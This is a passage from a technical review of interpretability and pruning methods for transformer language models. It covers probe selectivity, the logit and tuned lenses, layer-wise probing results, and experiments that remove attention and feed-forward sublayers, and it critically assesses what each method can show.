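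Low selectivity can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the information a control task needs. A vector that identifies its word does contain that information, because the random tag depends only on the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes only that researchers can't tell what a probe relied on when its selectivity is low.

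A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would recover the answer when patched in. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers it focused on beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For film reviews, a comparable control might shuffle the labels among reviews of the same film, to test whether the probe has only learned which films people like.

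### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It takes the residual stream $h_l$ on entry to layer $l$, normalises it and applies the final classifier, whose matrix is $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l).$$

The intact model computes the same thing after adding the outputs of all the remaining layers:

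$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j \ge l}(a_j + m_j)\Big).$$

The logit lens amounts to zero-ablating both sublayers in every layer from $l$ upward, so it also removes their average output.

In GPT-2, the predictions from successive layers approached the final answer fairly steadily. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens worked less well on other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token, not a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently gave some tokens too much probability. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities diverged from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a 12-billion-parameter one differ by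 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

One cause is that the model may encode the same feature along different directions at different depths. Nonsense from the logit lens at layer 10 is therefore poor evidence that the representation hasn't formed by then. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for this by adding a translator to each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

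The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average output of the missing layers, much like the constant in optimal ablation. The matrix $A_l$ maps the directions that layer $l$ uses onto those that the final classifier uses. Training minimises the divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones, in 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's own output rather than the correct answer, so training does not reward the translator for extracting knowledge that the model lacks.

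The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and was much less biased. A translator trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss.

The logit lens assumes that every layer already uses the final layer's directions and that the remaining layers add nothing. The tuned lens assumes only that a linear map plus a constant can convert a layer's representation into the final layer's, but this map can also learn correlations between early representations and the final output. If "good" usually leads the model to "positive", a map trained at layer 3 can predict "positive" from "good" alone, before "not" has had any effect. An early correct prediction may therefore reflect what later layers usually do rather than what the model has already computed.

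Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens and the model rely on the same features. They searched for the directions that most influenced the lens and deleted them from the model's residual stream. Deleting them also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output. This is good evidence for the lens in general, but it doesn't validate a particular reading at a given layer.

### BERT, layer by layer

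Probes have a longer record than the tuned lens. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, trained linear probes on every layer of BERT, a 12-layer text encoder, and of XLNet, another language model with 12 layers. Three of their BERT tasks show how much the depth can vary:

| Layer of BERT | Part of speech | Film sentiment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
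| Embedding | 89.6% | 50.9% | 31.8% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 78.4% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 80.2% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 96.0% | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 96.3% | 86.2% | 71.6% |
| 8 | 96.0% | 90.6% | 76.4% |
| 10 | 95.6% | 90.6% | 80.3% |
| 12 | 95.1% | 90.1% | 82.0% |

In the entailment task, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The embedding row is a useful baseline because the embeddings contain no context. A probe on them still gets 89.6% of the tags right, so most of the accuracy on this task comes from the word itself. The sentence tasks start at about chance because their probe reads the class token, which has the same starting vector for every input.

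Dalvi and colleagues compared each layer with a classifier that could use all the layers at once. BERT came within 1% of that classifier from layer 2 for parts of speech, layer 8 for sentiment and layer 11 for entailment. XLNet did so from layer 1 for parts of speech and layer 7 for the other two tasks. They concluded that information about individual words is available throughout most of the network, while sentence tasks need context that only the higher layers have.

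That is plausible, but their set-up exaggerates the contrast. For parts of speech, they used the pretrained model and read each word's own vector. For the sentence tasks, they first fine-tuned the model on the task and then read the class token. Fine-tuning trains the model to encode the answer in the class token after the last layer, but not any earlier. Sentiment may have been decodable from the word vectors well before layer 8. The gap between layer 2 and layer 8 therefore reflects differences in training and in the token read, as well as in the task.

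Dalvi and colleagues call a layer redundant for a task when its probe nearly matches a classifier that uses all the layers. They used this redundancy to save computation by running only the lower layers and training a new classifier on their vectors. On word-level tasks, this made BERT 2.8 times faster on average and XLNet 6.2 times faster. On sentence tasks, BERT was only 1.1 times faster and XLNet 1.6 times. But a layer that is redundant in this sense may still be essential to the layers above it. For example, a probe on layer 5 of BERT identifies parts of speech very accurately, but this doesn't show whether layer 6 would work without layer 5.

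### Do simple concepts come first?

Jin and colleagues extended this kind of study to decoders and proposed that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They probed nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on nine yes-or-no datasets. Their results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 40 layers, include these accuracies:

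| Task | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 67% depth | 83% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in this country? | 48.1% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Is this film review positive? | 73.2% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Questions needing several facts (StrategyQA) | 56.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 69.3% |
| Is the coin still heads up after these flips? | 47.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 70.0% | 64.5% |

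On the cities and film review tasks, the probes nearly reached their peak accuracy a quarter of the way through the network. On the two reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked around the middle and then fell. Probing only the last layer would badly underestimate how much could be decoded on the coin task. Within a model family, probe accuracy tended to plateau at a smaller fraction of the depth in larger models, with exceptions in the Qwen and Gemma families.

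Belrose and colleagues similarly found with the tuned lens that examples a model needed many training steps to learn also tended to be classified in later layers.

But the general rule is weaker than the table suggests, because it is partly true by definition. Jin and colleagues classed a dataset as easy if probes did well on it at shallow or middle depth, and as complex if they didn't. They also ranked the datasets independently by asking three language models the questions directly, and this ranking only partly agrees with the first. The models averaged 64.9% on CommonClaim, a set of general factual statements, and 66.0% on detecting sarcasm, both below their 69.7% on StrategyQA. Yet the paper counts CommonClaim and sarcasm as easy and StrategyQA as complex.

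CommonClaim is another example of how accuracy can hide a change, because one class is much larger than the other. Jin and colleagues say that models already understand this task in shallow layers, because the accuracy curve is nearly flat. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy was 74.1% at the first layer and 75.0% at the last. But the F1 score, which measures how well a probe finds one of the two classes, was only 0.034 out of 1 at the first layer, because the probe gave the more common answer nearly every time. Halfway through the layers, F1 had risen to 0.515 while accuracy had gained less than two points, so the property had become more decodable with depth.

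### The Concept Allocation Zone

Probing studies often look for the best layer for each concept. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026), an independent researcher, argues against looking for a single layer because a concept often becomes separable at several depths. This report describes version 2 of the paper, from August 2026, which retracts several claims made in the first version, from May.

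Henry tracked seven concepts (credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence) through 35 models from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept had 250 pairs of contrasting texts, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Concepts like credibility have no standard word that a logit lens could detect, so Henry directly compared the last-token vectors of the two groups of texts.

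The main measure is separation. Let $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$ be the mean vectors of the two groups at layer $l$, and $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ their covariance matrices. Then

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B)}}.$$

The denominator is the typical distance between a text's vector and the mean of its own group. If the two means are 6 apart and the typical distance is 5, separation is 1.2. The measure needs no training, but it counts spread in every direction equally. A few large entries unrelated to the concept can make separation low even where a linear probe would tell the groups apart perfectly. Henry acknowledges that $S$ doesn't always track linear separability.

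Coherence is the share of all the variation, with both groups pooled, that lies along its largest direction:

$$C(l) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. High coherence doesn't mean that the concept is well encoded, because the largest direction may be unrelated to it. Velocity is the change in separation from one layer to the next, after averaging over three neighbouring layers:

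$$v(l) = \tilde{S}(l) - \tilde{S}(l-1).$$

It is positive where separation is growing. A concept allocation zone is the layers around one peak in $S$, bounded by the troughs on either side. Every layer therefore belongs to some zone, and a zone can be as long as the whole network.

Henry found an average of 2.20 zones per concept per model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, temporal order had peaks at layers 4 and 12. The count depends on the minimum size set for a peak. In GPT-2 XL, lowering that minimum from 10% of the maximum separation to 0.5% raised the total for the seven concepts from 7 to 10.

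The direction that separates the groups seems to differ between peaks. In 34 cases with several peaks, Henry compared the direction at a shallow peak with the one at a deep peak. The average cosine for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, where 1 would mean the same direction and random directions would give about 0.02. A probe trained at one peak would probably work poorly at the other. It is unclear whether these are two separate encodings or one that rotates gradually. None of the 34 cases involved sentiment, so a single best layer may be less misleading for film reviews than for credibility.

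Before running the full analysis, Henry published seven predictions. None held up:

| Prediction | Verdict in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Deleting a concept's direction works best in the middle of a zone | Not supported |
| Concepts form in a consistent order across models | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider zones | Exploratory, with only six concepts |
| Concepts with similar vocabulary fade more in the last layers | Not testable, because it assumed a single peak |
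| Zones at matching depths align best between models | Deferred to later work |
| Shallow peaks reflect single words, deep peaks combinations of words | Not supported |
| Architecture, not size, determines how common multiple peaks are | Indeterminate |

Only the prediction about order bears on Jin and colleagues' rule. If simple concepts reliably came first, different models should rank the seven concepts similarly by depth. Henry measured each model's agreement with the average ranking on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.05, with 17 models positive and 12 negative. Version 1 had reported 0.473, with every model positive, but Henry could not reproduce that figure. Using the depth of the tallest peak instead of the highest-scoring zone raises the new figure to 0.43. A companion paper by Henry with 17 concepts and 28 models found 0.404. There may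 well be a moderate tendency towards a common order, but the result depends on which peak is used to define a concept's depth.

Henry also tested whether the zones matter by ablating the direction that separates the two groups. In Pythia-1.4B, this reduced the separation for temporal order by 46.5% in the shallow zone and 77.5% in the deep one. In the companion paper, the effect of ablation exceeded 20 percentage points in 98% of cases at the faintest peaks, compared with 28% at layers far from any peak. The ratio between these rates depends on the threshold, rising from about 1.7 at 5 points to about 20 at 50.

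These results are partly circular. Henry chose the layers for their high separation, then deleted the direction that defines it. The difference between the group means disappears at that layer by construction, so only the loss that persists to the last layer is informative. One test avoided this problem by measuring the effect on the model's next-token predictions. Deleting the direction changed them in 27 of 28 models, but deleting it at a peak had no more effect than deleting it at a matched control layer. So there is no evidence yet that the peaks are where the model's behaviour depends most on the concept.

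The failed prediction about the middle of a zone led to an observation about redundancy. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the concept's direction persists after the peak, and the choice of which later layer to delete it from makes little difference. The choice matters more in Qwen and Gemma models. The first group is also older, so the cause of this difference is unclear.

Version 2 withdraws version 1's claims that models switch abruptly between encodings, that the zones can predict which models will be sensitive to the choice of layer, and that models align best with each other at matching depths. It also reduces the average number of zones from 3.4 to 2.20. Depth estimates can be sensitive to the choice of texts. After Henry rebuilt the dataset, the main peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45 of 48. In a separate check on four models, using texts from 14 generators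 instead of one shifted the peaks by a median of 9.4% of the model's depth. The texts for moral valence contrasted opposite moral judgements rather than the presence and absence of one, so those curves measure a different concept from the one in their label.

### When the probe does the work

A probe can compute something that the network hasn't. Let $n = -1$ if a review contains "not" and $n = 1$ otherwise, and let $g = 1$ for "good" and $g = -1$ for "bad". The verdict is the product $n \times g$. Suppose a layer stores $n$ and $g$ in separate entries and has not combined them. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to multiply them and reach 100% accuracy, which would make it look as if the layer had already computed the verdict. A linear probe can't multiply them, so if the four combinations are equally common, it gets at most three of them right, or 75%.

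A linear probe can still do a small part of the task itself, though, because it can add and subtract. If a vector records how much praise and how much criticism a long review contains, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and classify most reviews correctly, even if the network never makes that comparison. Control tasks with random word labels wouldn't detect this, because the probe isn't memorising anything.

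Nor can a probe, however selective, show whether later layers use the property, as the nesting depth of brackets in the two-layer models illustrated.

These limits matter for Jin and colleagues' suggestion to find the layer where a concept becomes decodable and prune the layers after it. Dalvi and colleagues' faster models show that this can work when an engineer attaches a newly trained classifier to the remaining layers. Without one, the model's own final classifier has to use the vector from the last remaining layer, and it may need the later layers to convert the answer into a form it can use. The coin-flip curve is similarly ambiguous. Between the middle and the top of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 64.5%, either because later layers discarded the answer or because they re-encoded it in a way that a linear probe can't decode.

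## Removing attention sublayers from language models

Removing attention tests whether a model still needs it at a given depth more directly than probing does, and early studies did this with single heads. Kadem and Zheng trace the method to two papers from 2019. Michel and colleagues zeroed BERT's heads one at a time, which took 144 evaluations per task because BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They found that most heads contributed very little. Voita and colleagues gave every head a mask that training could switch off, with a penalty that pushed the model to rely on fewer heads. Both papers found that a majority of heads could be removed without a catastrophic loss.

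### Ranking sublayers by how far they turn the stream

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, removed whole attention sublayers from decoders with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first gave each sublayer an importance score, which compares the residual stream before and after the sublayer adds its output:

$$S_l = 1 - \cos(h_l,\ h_l + a_l).$$

The score is 0 if attention leaves the direction of the stream unchanged, and it grows as attention changes that direction more. He et al. scored feed-forward sublayers the same way and averaged all the scores over 256 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. They then zero-ablated the $n$ lowest-scoring sublayers by deleting them and the normalisation in front of each, all at once and without retraining.

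The comparison has to include the residual stream. A sublayer's output can be tiny and still point in a completely different direction from its input, so comparing only those two would give that sublayer a high score. When He and colleagues ranked attention sublayers this way and removed eight, average accuracy on four tests was 37.7%, compared with 65.3% when they used the score above.

The main benchmark consisted of eight multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and WinoGrande (choosing which of two nouns fits a blank). The Llama 3 models were evaluated on only four of these, so averages can be compared within a row of this table but not between all rows. The number of attention sublayers removed is in brackets.

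| Model | Attention sublayers | Intact | 20–25% removed | 37.5–40% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 68.2% | 68.1% (8) | 66.1% (16) | 64.9% (20) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 70.3% | 69.8% (8) | 67.3% (12) | not reported |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 73.9% | 73.8% (16) | 73.8% (32) | 71.5% (40) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 67.6% | 67.4% (8) | 65.8% (12) | 55.4% (16) |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 75.1% | 75.0% (16) | 75.2% (32) | 73.3% (40) |

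All five models' scores fell by half a point or less without the first fifth or quarter of their attention sublayers. The two largest models lost almost nothing even without 32 of their 80 attention sublayers. Removing half of the attention sublayers in Llama-2-70B also made it generate text 48% faster.

Llama-3-8B did much worse at the same proportion. Guessing would score about 31% on average across its four tests. The model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing with 16 attention sublayers removed, but only a fifth with 20 removed, when it scored 38.6%. The losses also differed between tests, with MMLU falling from 63.9% to 38.2% and WinoGrande only from 77.8% to 72.8% as the number of removed sublayers rose from 12 to 16.

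The journal version, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), keeps the main conclusion and adds that the redundancy also appears in randomly initialised models. It attributes the redundancy to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar, and low-magnitude attention outputs. The result for untrained models complicates the interpretation, because a random network can't answer MMLU questions with or without attention. Redundancy there shows only how little attention changes the residual stream, and can't show that a task is possible without attention.

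### Attention against feed-forward sublayers

Removing feed-forward sublayers reduced accuracy much more than removing attention sublayers. Without eight feed-forward sublayers, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.9% in Llama-2-13B and from 70.3% to 53.4% in Mistral-7B. In Llama-2-70B, removing 32 feed-forward sublayers lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 55.7%, while removing 32 attention sublayers lowered it by 0.1 points.

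Size explains only part of the difference. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a feed-forward sublayer has about 135 million parameters and an attention sublayer about 67 million. If the ratio is similar in Llama-2-13B, then 16 attention sublayers contain about as many parameters as eight feed-forward ones. Removing the 16 attention sublayers still does less damage than removing the eight feed-forward ones, leaving 66.1% rather than 61.9%.

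Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, found the same contrast when they removed sublayers from the top third of Llama 2 models, choosing them by position rather than by a score. The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% when intact, 56.8% without the attention sublayers in those layers, and 48.2% without the feed-forward sublayers.

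But the averages hide a reversal on one of the four tests:

| Llama-2-13B, test | Intact | No attention in the top third | No feed-forward in the top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 59.6% | 55.6% | 41.6% |
| HellaSwag | 82.1% | 80.1% | 56.9% |
| MMLU | 55.4% | 51.3% | 53.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 36.9% | 40.1% | 40.7% |

On MMLU, removing attention hurt slightly more than removing the feed-forward sublayers. The gap was wider in the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 46.6% intact, 39.4% without the attention sublayers and 43.9% without the feed-forward sublayers. One possible reason is that MMLU answers are usually a letter from A to D, which attention has to move to the last token, while HellaSwag is scored by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depends on predicting many ordinary words well. Neither model's results show that attention is generally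 less important than the feed-forward sublayers.

TruthfulQA also inflates the average. It tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and removing either kind of sublayer raised the score. Tyukin and colleagues suggest that shrinking a model can make it more truthful, but a damaged model may just be worse at reproducing the misconceptions it learned. Without TruthfulQA, the drop in the average from removing attention in the top third of the 13-billion-parameter model doubles, from 1.7 points to 3.4.

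The contrast reverses more strongly when the model has to compress a text into a single vector. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2025) studied E5-Mistral, a 32-layer model that represents queries and documents as vectors so that a search engine can match them. The study used the same cosine score and measured how well the model ranked relevant documents on 13 search tasks, scored out of 100.

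| Sublayers removed from E5-Mistral | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 57.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 24.7 |

Next-word prediction can often rely on nearby words, as Lei and colleagues point out, but a search vector has to combine information from the whole text. This could explain why attention matters more for search vectors.

Lei and colleagues also removed sublayers from the original Mistral-7B before training it for retrieval. The model scored 56.1 with all its sublayers, 53.7 without 16 attention sublayers and 55.3 without 16 feed-forward ones. A network trained after the removal can keep most of its score with half its attention sublayers, though removing feed-forward sublayers still lowered the score less. Removal without retraining measures what the trained network depends on, which can be much more than the task needs, so the fall to 2.7 doesn't mean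 that retrieval requires more than 16 attention sublayers.

### The removed sublayers are mostly in the upper half

He and colleagues found that deep layers, apart from the last few, usually have the lowest scores. As they removed more sublayers, they generally moved from deeper layers towards shallower ones. The order was similar in the 70-billion-parameter models.

Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, scored the attention sublayers of two 40-layer models. The 16 lowest-scoring sublayers were in layers 25 to 40 of the first LLaMA-13B and layers 24 to 39 of Llama-2-13B. Removing these 16 from the first LLaMA-13B therefore removed all attention from layer 25 upward, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. If a drop of 1.5 points in that average is tolerated, the representations these tests need had formed by the end of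 layer 24.

This raises the question of whether the score does more than identify the upper layers. He and colleagues compared several ways of choosing attention sublayers in Mistral-7B, which averaged 67.0% intact on the four tests they used:

| Rule for choosing sublayers | 4 removed | 8 removed | 12 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 61.5% | 49.6% | 39.4% |
| Deepest first | 66.9% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
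| Smallest output relative to the stream | 67.0% | 66.8% | 62.3% |
| Lowest cosine score | 67.0% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

Removing attention sublayers by cosine score easily beat removing them at random, but so did removing them from the top down. The score had no real advantage over the top-down rule for up to eight sublayers, and a 3.3-point advantage at 12. Most of its success therefore comes from keeping the early layers, so beating random choice across the whole stack is a weak test of whether the score can tell which upper sublayers are expendable.

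Saikumar and Varghese went further and ranked attention sublayers without running the model at all. Their score, Gate-Norm, uses only the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which turn the normalised stream into queries and keys:

$$m_l = \lVert W_{Q,l} W_{K,l}^{\top} \rVert_F.$$

The symbol on the right is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If this value is small, each query matches every key about equally well, so every token spreads its attention almost evenly. Saikumar and Varghese argue that such a sublayer can't usefully mix information between tokens.

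Gate-Norm did about as well as the cosine score. After removing 16 attention sublayers from the first LLaMA-13B, average accuracy was 66.6% with Gate-Norm and 66.4% with the cosine score. In Llama-2-13B, accuracy was 66.4% with both methods, compared with 67.8% for the intact model. Of the 16 sublayers removed with each method, 12 were the same in the first model and 14 in the second. Gate-Norm took about 300 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

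The argument for Gate-Norm is weaker than its results. Attention spread evenly over the visible tokens still adds the average of their values, which can be informative. For a film review, it could reflect the balance of favourable and unfavourable words. The derivation treats this average as a shift that all tokens share and subtracts it before measuring the change, but deleting the sublayer deletes the shift too. In a decoder, the shift also differs between tokens, since later tokens average over more text. Gate-Norm works on these models and tests, but a low value doesn't prove that the sublayer was inactive.

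### What a low score can miss

The cosine score has a similar gap between the measurement and the conclusion. For a small update, only the part perpendicular to the stream has much effect on it. If that part is a fraction $r$ of the stream's length, then

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}} \approx \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

The squaring makes modest updates look negligible. An update with $r = 0.3$ scores about 0.042, and one with $r = 0.15$ scores about 0.011.

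An update parallel to the stream scores exactly zero, whatever its length, unless it reverses the stream. Saikumar and Varghese overlook this case when they argue that a cosine of 1 means the update has vanished. Lengthening the stream still has an effect, because it makes later sublayers' updates smaller relative to the stream.

Their direct measurements are better evidence. In LLaMA-13B, the attention output was about 1.4 times as long as the incoming stream in the first layer, about 0.3 times in layers 5 to 16, and less than 0.15 times after layer 22. By layer 40 the ratio was about 0.08. Saikumar and Varghese conclude that deep attention layers learn to suppress their own output during training. The updates are small relative to the stream, but the final classifier may be sensitive to their direction. Suppose the stream has length 100 and attention adds 2 along the direction that separates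 "positive" from "negative". The score is only 0.0002, but if the rest of the stream favours neither answer, that addition determines which one the model gives.

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) makes this objection for whole layers and includes a proof. A layer can have an arbitrarily low score and still affect the output, while others score high by making large changes in dimensions that don't matter. In OLMo, an open research model, layer 16 has a very low score, but removing it substantially affects performance. Across three models and ten tasks, the paper finds some correlation between the score and the damage from removal, but reports that the score misrepresented a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases. That figure is for whole layers and could be higher or lower for attention sublayers.

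Averaging the score over tokens can also hide a sublayer that matters at only a few of them. For example, one attention sublayer might add nothing to most tokens but, at one token in a hundred, bring in a negation with an update perpendicular to the stream and half as long. Its score is 0.106 at that token but only about 0.001 on average. A second sublayer might add a perpendicular update a tenth as long as the stream to every token, none of it relevant to the task. Its average score is 0.005, so an experimenter who removes the lowest-scoring sublayers first would remove the useful one before this one.

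Experiments by He and colleagues include two warning signs. The first is that recalculating the scores after each removal led to a clearly worse choice of sublayers, though it should help if the score measures what the model needs. With eight attention sublayers removed, Mistral-7B averaged 62.1% using recalculated scores and 66.9% using the original scores. On MMLU the gap was nearly ten points. He and colleagues nevertheless call the two procedures comparable.

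The second came from long prompts. He and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adapted for long texts, between one and five labelled examples of each of 77 kinds of banking request, and asked it to classify a new one. The prompts ran from 2,000 to 14,000 tokens. Average accuracy was 65.6% for the intact model, 61.4% without four attention sublayers, 48.0% without eight, and 39.0% without eight feed-forward sublayers. With 100 test requests at each length, differences of a few points could be noise, but the 17.6-point fall after removing eight attention sublayers is too large to be. The usual tests have much shorter prompts, so they may not detect the loss of attention that finds the relevant example in a long prompt.

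*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two ways of choosing a whole layer to remove, a similarity measure and a test that swaps two layers and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. On Qwen3-8B, removing the layer chosen by similarity raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better) by 9.6%, while removing the layer chosen by the swap test raised it by 2.5%. The similarity measure differed from He and colleagues' score, but the result again favours checking a layer's effect on the output before calling it unimportant.

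To test whether attention adds anything new, *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) trained linear probes to predict each attention sublayer's output from the state before attention. The average score, where 1 is a perfect prediction, was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for GPT-2 Medium, and the middle layers reached 0.97 to 0.99. The paper concludes that attention mostly retrieves information the token already has.

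An attention sublayer's output may be predictable because the sublayer duplicates earlier work, even if that output is large, but there are other possible causes. A head that attends only to its own token produces a linear function of that token's normalised vector, and a head that always attends to the first token may add nearly the same vector every time. A probe could predict the output of both heads. The small part of a sublayer's output that the probe can't predict might be the information from other tokens that the task needs. Deleting the sublayer would also remove the predictable part, which later layers may depend on.

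### Shared work or idle sublayers

When many attention sublayers contribute to the same computation, accuracy can stay flat as the first few are removed and then drop as more are. This pattern therefore doesn't establish that the first sublayers removed were unused and the later ones necessary.

Suppose a model has 12 attention sublayers in its upper half. In one version, eight are idle and four are essential. In the other, all 12 supply overlapping evidence and any four are enough. If an experimenter removes sublayers one at a time, starting with the idle ones in the first version, accuracy holds in both versions until eight are gone and falls with the ninth. Removing that ninth sublayer alone would cause the same failure in the first version but would not reduce accuracy in the second, where it became essential only because the other eight were missing.

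Perplexity gives some evidence for distinguishing these cases, which accuracy can't do. In the first LLaMA-13B, Saikumar and Varghese measured a perplexity of about 5.1 with all attention sublayers in place, 5.5 without the seven lowest-scoring ones and 8.6 without 16. The increase shows that at least some of those 16 were helping to predict text, even though average accuracy without them stayed within 1.5 points of the intact model's.

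The increase in loss per removed sublayer is also too uneven for a simple division into idle and essential sublayers. In Llama-2-13B, perplexity rose from about 4.9 to 5.8 over the first 13 removals, then to 14.7 over the next seven. Each removal therefore added about 0.012 to the loss on average over the first 13 and 0.13 over the next seven, roughly ten times as much. A more natural explanation is that the remaining sublayers could compensate for the early removals until they ran out of capacity. Each of the last seven could instead be ten times as valuable on its own, but the relative size of attention outputs changes fairly gradually over these depths, at least in the original LLaMA-13B, with no matching jump.

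Small updates can add up to a large change. Sixteen updates, each a tenth as long as the stream, would all have low cosine scores. Their sum would be 0.4 times the stream's length if they were perpendicular to one another, and 1.6 times its length if they all pointed in the same direction.

Results from the original LLaMA-13B also hint that attention sublayers share work. The cosine score and Gate-Norm selected different sets of 16 sublayers, and removing either set lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Together the sets contain 20 distinct sublayers. If none of the 20 did anything useful, removing them all should do just as little harm, but perplexity rises sharply when either method removes more than about 16. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 20 sublayers that each method removes may not be the 20 in the combined set.

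Random removal provides a rougher check. If every attention sublayer contributed a fixed amount to accuracy, removing twice as many at random should, on average, double the loss. In Mistral-7B, removing four lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, so removing eight should lower it by 11 and removing 12 by 16.5. The actual losses were 17.4 and 27.6 points. This is consistent with the loss of one sublayer making the others more important. However, the figures average only five random draws, so one draw that included an indispensable early sublayer could distort them. The poor results of random removal also show that the sharing can't extend equally across the stack, because the early sublayers are much harder to replace.

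Accumulated disturbance could produce the same pattern, if later layers still work when the stream is slightly altered but fail when it is heavily altered. Saikumar and Varghese's retraining experiment suggests that this could cause much of the damage. They removed 20 attention sublayers from Llama-2-13B and then trained small adapters on the attention weights for 2,000 steps. With the cosine score, perplexity fell from 14.7 to 6.3, not far above the original 4.9. The remaining sublayers may have learned to handle the altered stream, or to do what the removed ones did. Some of the recovery may also come from training on text similar to the test, because the adapters were trained on WikiText-2, the collection of articles also used to measure perplexity.

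The explanation may differ between models. In Llama-3-70B, all four test scores stayed within half a point of their original values with 32 attention sublayers removed, and the average then declined gradually, to 71.0% with 48 removed. Some of those 32 could contribute nothing on these tests. In Llama-3-8B, where accuracy collapsed between 12 and 16 removals, it would be useful to restore the 12 sublayers removed first and remove only the next four. If accuracy returned to normal, those four would be essential only when the other 12 were missing.

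## Blocking attention from a given depth onward

Removing the lowest-scoring attention sublayers shows how many a model can do without, but some of those that remain are usually near the top of the model and could still bring in information from earlier tokens. To find the depth at which a model has collected all the information a task needs, an experimenter has to block attention in every layer above some layer $k$. If accuracy doesn't drop, the representation at layer $k$ already contained that information.

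### Why the last token must hold what the answer needs

Let $r_k$ be the last token's vector at the end of layer $k$. In a decoder with no attention above that layer, the scores depend on this vector alone:

$$\text{scores} = F_k(r_k).$$

The function $F_k$ consists of the feed-forward sublayers above layer $k$, followed by the final classifier. If the model still answers correctly, $r_k$ must contain all the information from the prompt needed to answer.

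A linear probe also uses only $r_k$, but its weights are trained separately from the model's, so it may find information that the model can't use. The logit lens uses the model's own weights but skips the later feed-forward sublayers, so it can fail on a vector that $F_k$ would turn into the right answer. Blocking attention avoids both problems because it applies the model's own later feed-forward sublayers to $r_k$.

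The simplest way to block attention is to skip the whole sublayer, but this also removes the sublayer's average output and whatever the last token gains by attending to itself. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more selective method called attention knockout. It sets the attention score between two chosen tokens to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes the attention weight between them zero.

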